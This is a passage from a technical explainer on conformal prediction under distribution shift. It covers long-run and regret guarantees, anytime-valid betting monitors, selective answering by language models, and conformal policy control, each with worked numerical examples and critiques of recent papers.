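Unlike a PAC guarantee, the long-run guarantee concerns the errors on the cases that actually arrived, so it involves no distribution and no failure probability δ, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the cases. But it does not limit the risk of an error for the next patient, because a 10% error rate over the past year is compatible with any probability of error tomorrow. A PAC guarantee does limit that risk, provided the patient comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

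The updates also need labels promptly. If biopsy results take three months, the hospital treats patients for three months before it can respond to a shift. If it biopsies only some patients, the bound covers only the error rate among those patients.

### Regret over individual cases

*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) replaces the long-run error rate with a stricter measure. Let c_t be the probability that the set for case t contains the true label, given all past cases and any random choices the method has made. This is calibration-conditional coverage with the whole past as the calibration set. The regret after T cases is

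E|c_1 − (1 − α)| + … + E|c_T − (1 − α)|

Coverage above the target on one day can no longer cancel coverage below it on another. For a method that returns every label with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, c_t is either 1 or 0. The gap is 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and 0.9 in the other, so the regret grows by an average of 0.18 per case, even though the average coverage is exactly 90%. But if the regret per case shrinks towards zero, the average coverage must approach the target.

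The paper assumes independent cases whose distribution may change, and a score trained on separate data. Its method, DriftOCP, works in rounds that triple in length and sets each round's threshold from the scores in the previous round. After every label, it checks the number of errors in all recent stretches of the current round, and it returns to short rounds if the number in any stretch is too far from what the target implies. If the distribution changes abruptly N times, the regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and no method that chooses thresholds from past scores can do better in the worst case. The paper proves similar upper and lower bounds for gradual drift.

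With three changes in 10,000 cases, the square root is 200, or an average gap of two percentage points per case, but this ignores large constants. For a round starting around the 1,000th patient, the proof uses an alarm threshold so high that the jump from 10% to 28% errors would trigger it only after about 150,000 patients. The round would end long before then. The theorem therefore shows how the difficulty grows with the number of changes, but does not certify the coverage of a particular hospital's sets. The hospital could not calculate its own regret either, because it sees only whether each set missed, not the probability c_t.

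### Checking a claimed risk at any moment

A hospital can also leave the prediction sets unadjusted and monitor the system for evidence that its risk exceeds the claimed level. An ordinary test-set bound is designed for a single test. If the hospital tests a fresh sample every month at δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one of the year's twelve upper bounds on the risk is too low can reach 46%.

An anytime-valid monitor keeps the chance of a false alarm below δ however often anyone looks. It uses the imaginary gambler from the section on risk control, who now bets on errors. After each case, the monitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

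1 + κ · (err − α)

where κ is a stake between 0 and 1/α, chosen before the outcome. If the risk of every case, given the past, is at most α, the bets do not favour the gambler and the expected wealth never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. The cases need not be independent or exchangeable.

For α = 0.1 and κ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a success multiplies it by 0.8. At δ = 0.05, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. If the true risk is 28%, this takes 23 to 32 patients on average. But if the risk is exactly 10% for the first 100 patients, the wealth typically shrinks by a factor of about 18,000, and detecting a later jump to 28% takes almost 80 more patients. Restarting the betting at intervals, with a share of δ for each restart, reduces this delay. The absence of an alarm does not certify safety,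 since the evidence may still be accumulating.

A conformal martingale uses the same idea to test exchangeability. For each new case, the developer computes a conformal p-value from the case's rank among all cases so far, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The gambler can bet that small p-values will be too common, for example by multiplying the wealth by 2.8 when the p-value is at most 0.1 and by 0.8 otherwise. Large wealth is evidence that the cases are not exchangeable.

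This method detects changes that may not be harmful. With other bets, the alarm could sound because patients had become easier to diagnose. The method can also miss a change, because new cases join the comparison group and make later ones look gradually less unusual.

### Monitoring a language model that may refuse

Kotte compared static calibration, adaptive updating and a monitor on 16 transfers between datasets. Six language models that extracted names from news text were tested on social-media posts and on Wikipedia, and four models that answered trivia questions were tested on search-engine questions. The target was an average loss of at most 10% among the answers given. Static thresholds missed it on 14 transfers, as did adaptive updating at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. On the remaining transfers, both methods refused all or nearly all cases. The tests were hard because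 the models' average loss on the new datasets was 40–84%, so any method would have had to refuse at least a third of the cases.

The result is weak evidence against adaptive conformal inference because the update rule, as printed, moves the threshold the wrong way. The model answers when its confidence score is at or above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after an error, so the model then answers more often. The results fit this reversal. On one transfer to social media, the smallest model answered 99% of cases with an average loss of 53%. If refusals count as zero loss, a correct rule that could refuse everything would have kept the average loss over all 1,287 cases within about 8 percentage points of the target.

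Kotte also reports that, under milder shifts, a static threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and an updated threshold in only one. The reversed rule could produce that result too, because it makes the model refuse more after each success.

Even a correct rule would control only the loss over all cases, but Kotte judged the methods by the loss among the answers given, which is a stricter standard.

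For each confidence threshold, the monitor computes an upper limit on the average loss so far across all cases that score above it. This requires the loss on withheld answers as well as released ones. The monitor allows answers only at thresholds whose limit is within the target. On the 16 transfers, it never wrongly certified a threshold, but it also refused every case.

The monitor released answers when the target was achievable. With a 10% target on a task of extracting fields from documents, it released 388 of 600 answers, all correct. It withheld the first 212 because its limit falls to 10% only after that many error-free cases. At a 40% target, it released 97% of one model's answers on news text, with an average loss of 25.8%.

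Kotte proves that no method that learns the loss only on the answers it releases can guarantee the loss among those answers at every moment under arbitrary shift. In the proof, an adversary makes the first released answer wrong, so the error rate is immediately 100%. Contrary to Kotte's conclusion, learning the loss on withheld answers as well does not solve the problem, because the same adversary can defeat the monitor by leaving the first 212 answers correct and making the 213th wrong. Full feedback gives the monitor a valid bound on the average loss so far at each threshold, but bounding the loss on the next answers also requires an assumption about how fast the risk can change.

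### Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, state such assumptions explicitly. Their example is a hospital whose own language model answers clinical questions and keeps learning from answers that pass an automatic check. The hospital's contract limits the share of released answers that fail the check, and the limit applies at every moment.

For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the method bets that answers passing the threshold fail the check at a rate below the limit α. When the wealth from a threshold's bets is high enough, the method certifies that threshold. It releases answers using the most permissive certified threshold. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among the N answers released so far is, at all times simultaneously, at most α plus an allowance for drift and a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N. The guarantee requires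 that less confident answers fail more often and that the set of safe thresholds does not change too much between restarts.

In the process that Khosravi and Huo describe, the hospital gets the result of the check before it decides whether to release the answer, so it could simply withhold every answer that fails. The method is more useful when the result arrives after that decision, for example from a human reviewer.

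The experiments created shift by reordering questions according to the model's confidence. They covered 12 settings with medical exam questions (MedQA) and four with school mathematics problems (GSM8K), each run ten times. A stream counted as a violation if the failure rate among released answers exceeded the limit at any point.

| Method | Violations in 160 streams | Settings in which it refused everything, of 16 |
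|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Conformal risk control | 36 | 9 |
| Learn then Test | 40 | 10 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Answering every question | 160 | 0 |

Adaptive conformal inference was bound to do badly here, because it is designed to meet a limit on average over the long run, not at every moment. Khosravi and Huo claim that, of the methods they compared, only theirs both met the limit and kept answering in every setting. The table contradicts the claim about answering, since their method refused every question in 9 of the 16 shifted settings.

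The claim fits the other experiments better. Without the adversarial reordering, the method had no violations in 480 streams from eight benchmarks. On the medical questions, where the model was wrong 31.5% of the time, the method released 39.4% of answers at a 20% limit, and 11.4% of those were wrong. On the mathematics problems, at a 5% limit, it released 71.7% of answers, and 2.6% of those were wrong. It also had no violations in 100 runs across five model-benchmark pairings in which the model kept training between rounds. In each pairing, it released at least half of the answers at the main target. The streams and runs reuse the same questions in different orders, so they amount to far fewer than 580 independent tests.

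### When a new policy changes the data

When a model keeps learning, its actions change, which changes the data it receives. A policy gives the probability of each action, such as each possible answer to a question, in each context. Calibration data collected under an old policy can understate the risk of a new one, because the new policy may give high probability to actions that were rare under the old one.

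*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for limiting how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one. The method uses the likelihood ratio between the two policies, which the developer can calculate for every action because both policies are known. For other kinds of shift, the developer usually has to estimate this ratio. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the trusted policy's probability, then rescales the results. A very small β gives back the trusted policy, and a large one leaves the new policy unchanged.

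Suppose a trusted assistant gives cautious answers 90% of the time and bold ones 10% of the time, and a new version gives 20% and 80%. With β = 0.5, the capped probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, which rescale to 80% and 20%. In 1,000 past cases from the trusted assistant, 9 of 900 cautious answers and 20 of 100 bold ones broke a safety rule. The capped policy gives bold answers twice as often as the trusted assistant and cautious answers 0.89 times as often. Its estimated risk is (20 × 2 + 9 × 0.89)/1,000, or 4.8%, compared with 2.9% for the trusted assistant and 16.2% for the new version without the cap.

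The developer can run the capped policy without retraining. The system draws an answer from the new policy. It always accepts a cautious answer, accepts a bold one with probability 1/16, and draws again after a rejection. This takes an average of four draws per accepted answer.

To choose β, the method starts at the trusted policy and moves towards the new one for as long as a conservatively adjusted risk estimate stays within the target. Because it stops at the first failure, it can't reach a later setting that would pass by luck. In the earlier example of 1,000 unsafe settings, conformal risk control had a 90% chance of finding one that passed by luck. This kind of search, starting from a safe setting, would get past the first unsafe one only 0.23% of the time.

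The proof relies on smoothness and a form of stability, roughly that replacing one calibration case hardly changes the result. It does not require the risk to change monotonically with β. The guarantee is on the expected loss, as in conformal risk control, and is not a PAC guarantee for one calibration set.

The method also assumes a stationary environment: contexts must keep coming from the same distribution, and the risk of a given action in a given context must not change. The ratio accounts for the change in the assistant's answers but not for how people respond to them. If doctors start sending harder questions because the new assistant seems more capable, the 4.8% estimate no longer applies. The method cannot try actions that the trusted policy never takes, because any multiple of their zero probability is still zero.

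Prinster and colleagues tested their methods on three tasks. The first was medical question answering, where they used their extension of conformal risk control, without regulating a policy, to control the share of false claims among those the system kept. This loss is not monotone. Their method came closer to the target than existing methods and kept more of the true claims. The second task was active learning, in which a model chooses the next cases to label and so changes its own data. Policy control gave finite-sample guarantees for this task, where earlier methods gave only large-sample ones. In the third task, a model proposed biological sequences to evaluate, some of which could not be made. Moderate risk control made the search safer and more effective, because the model used fewer evaluations on sequences that could not be made.
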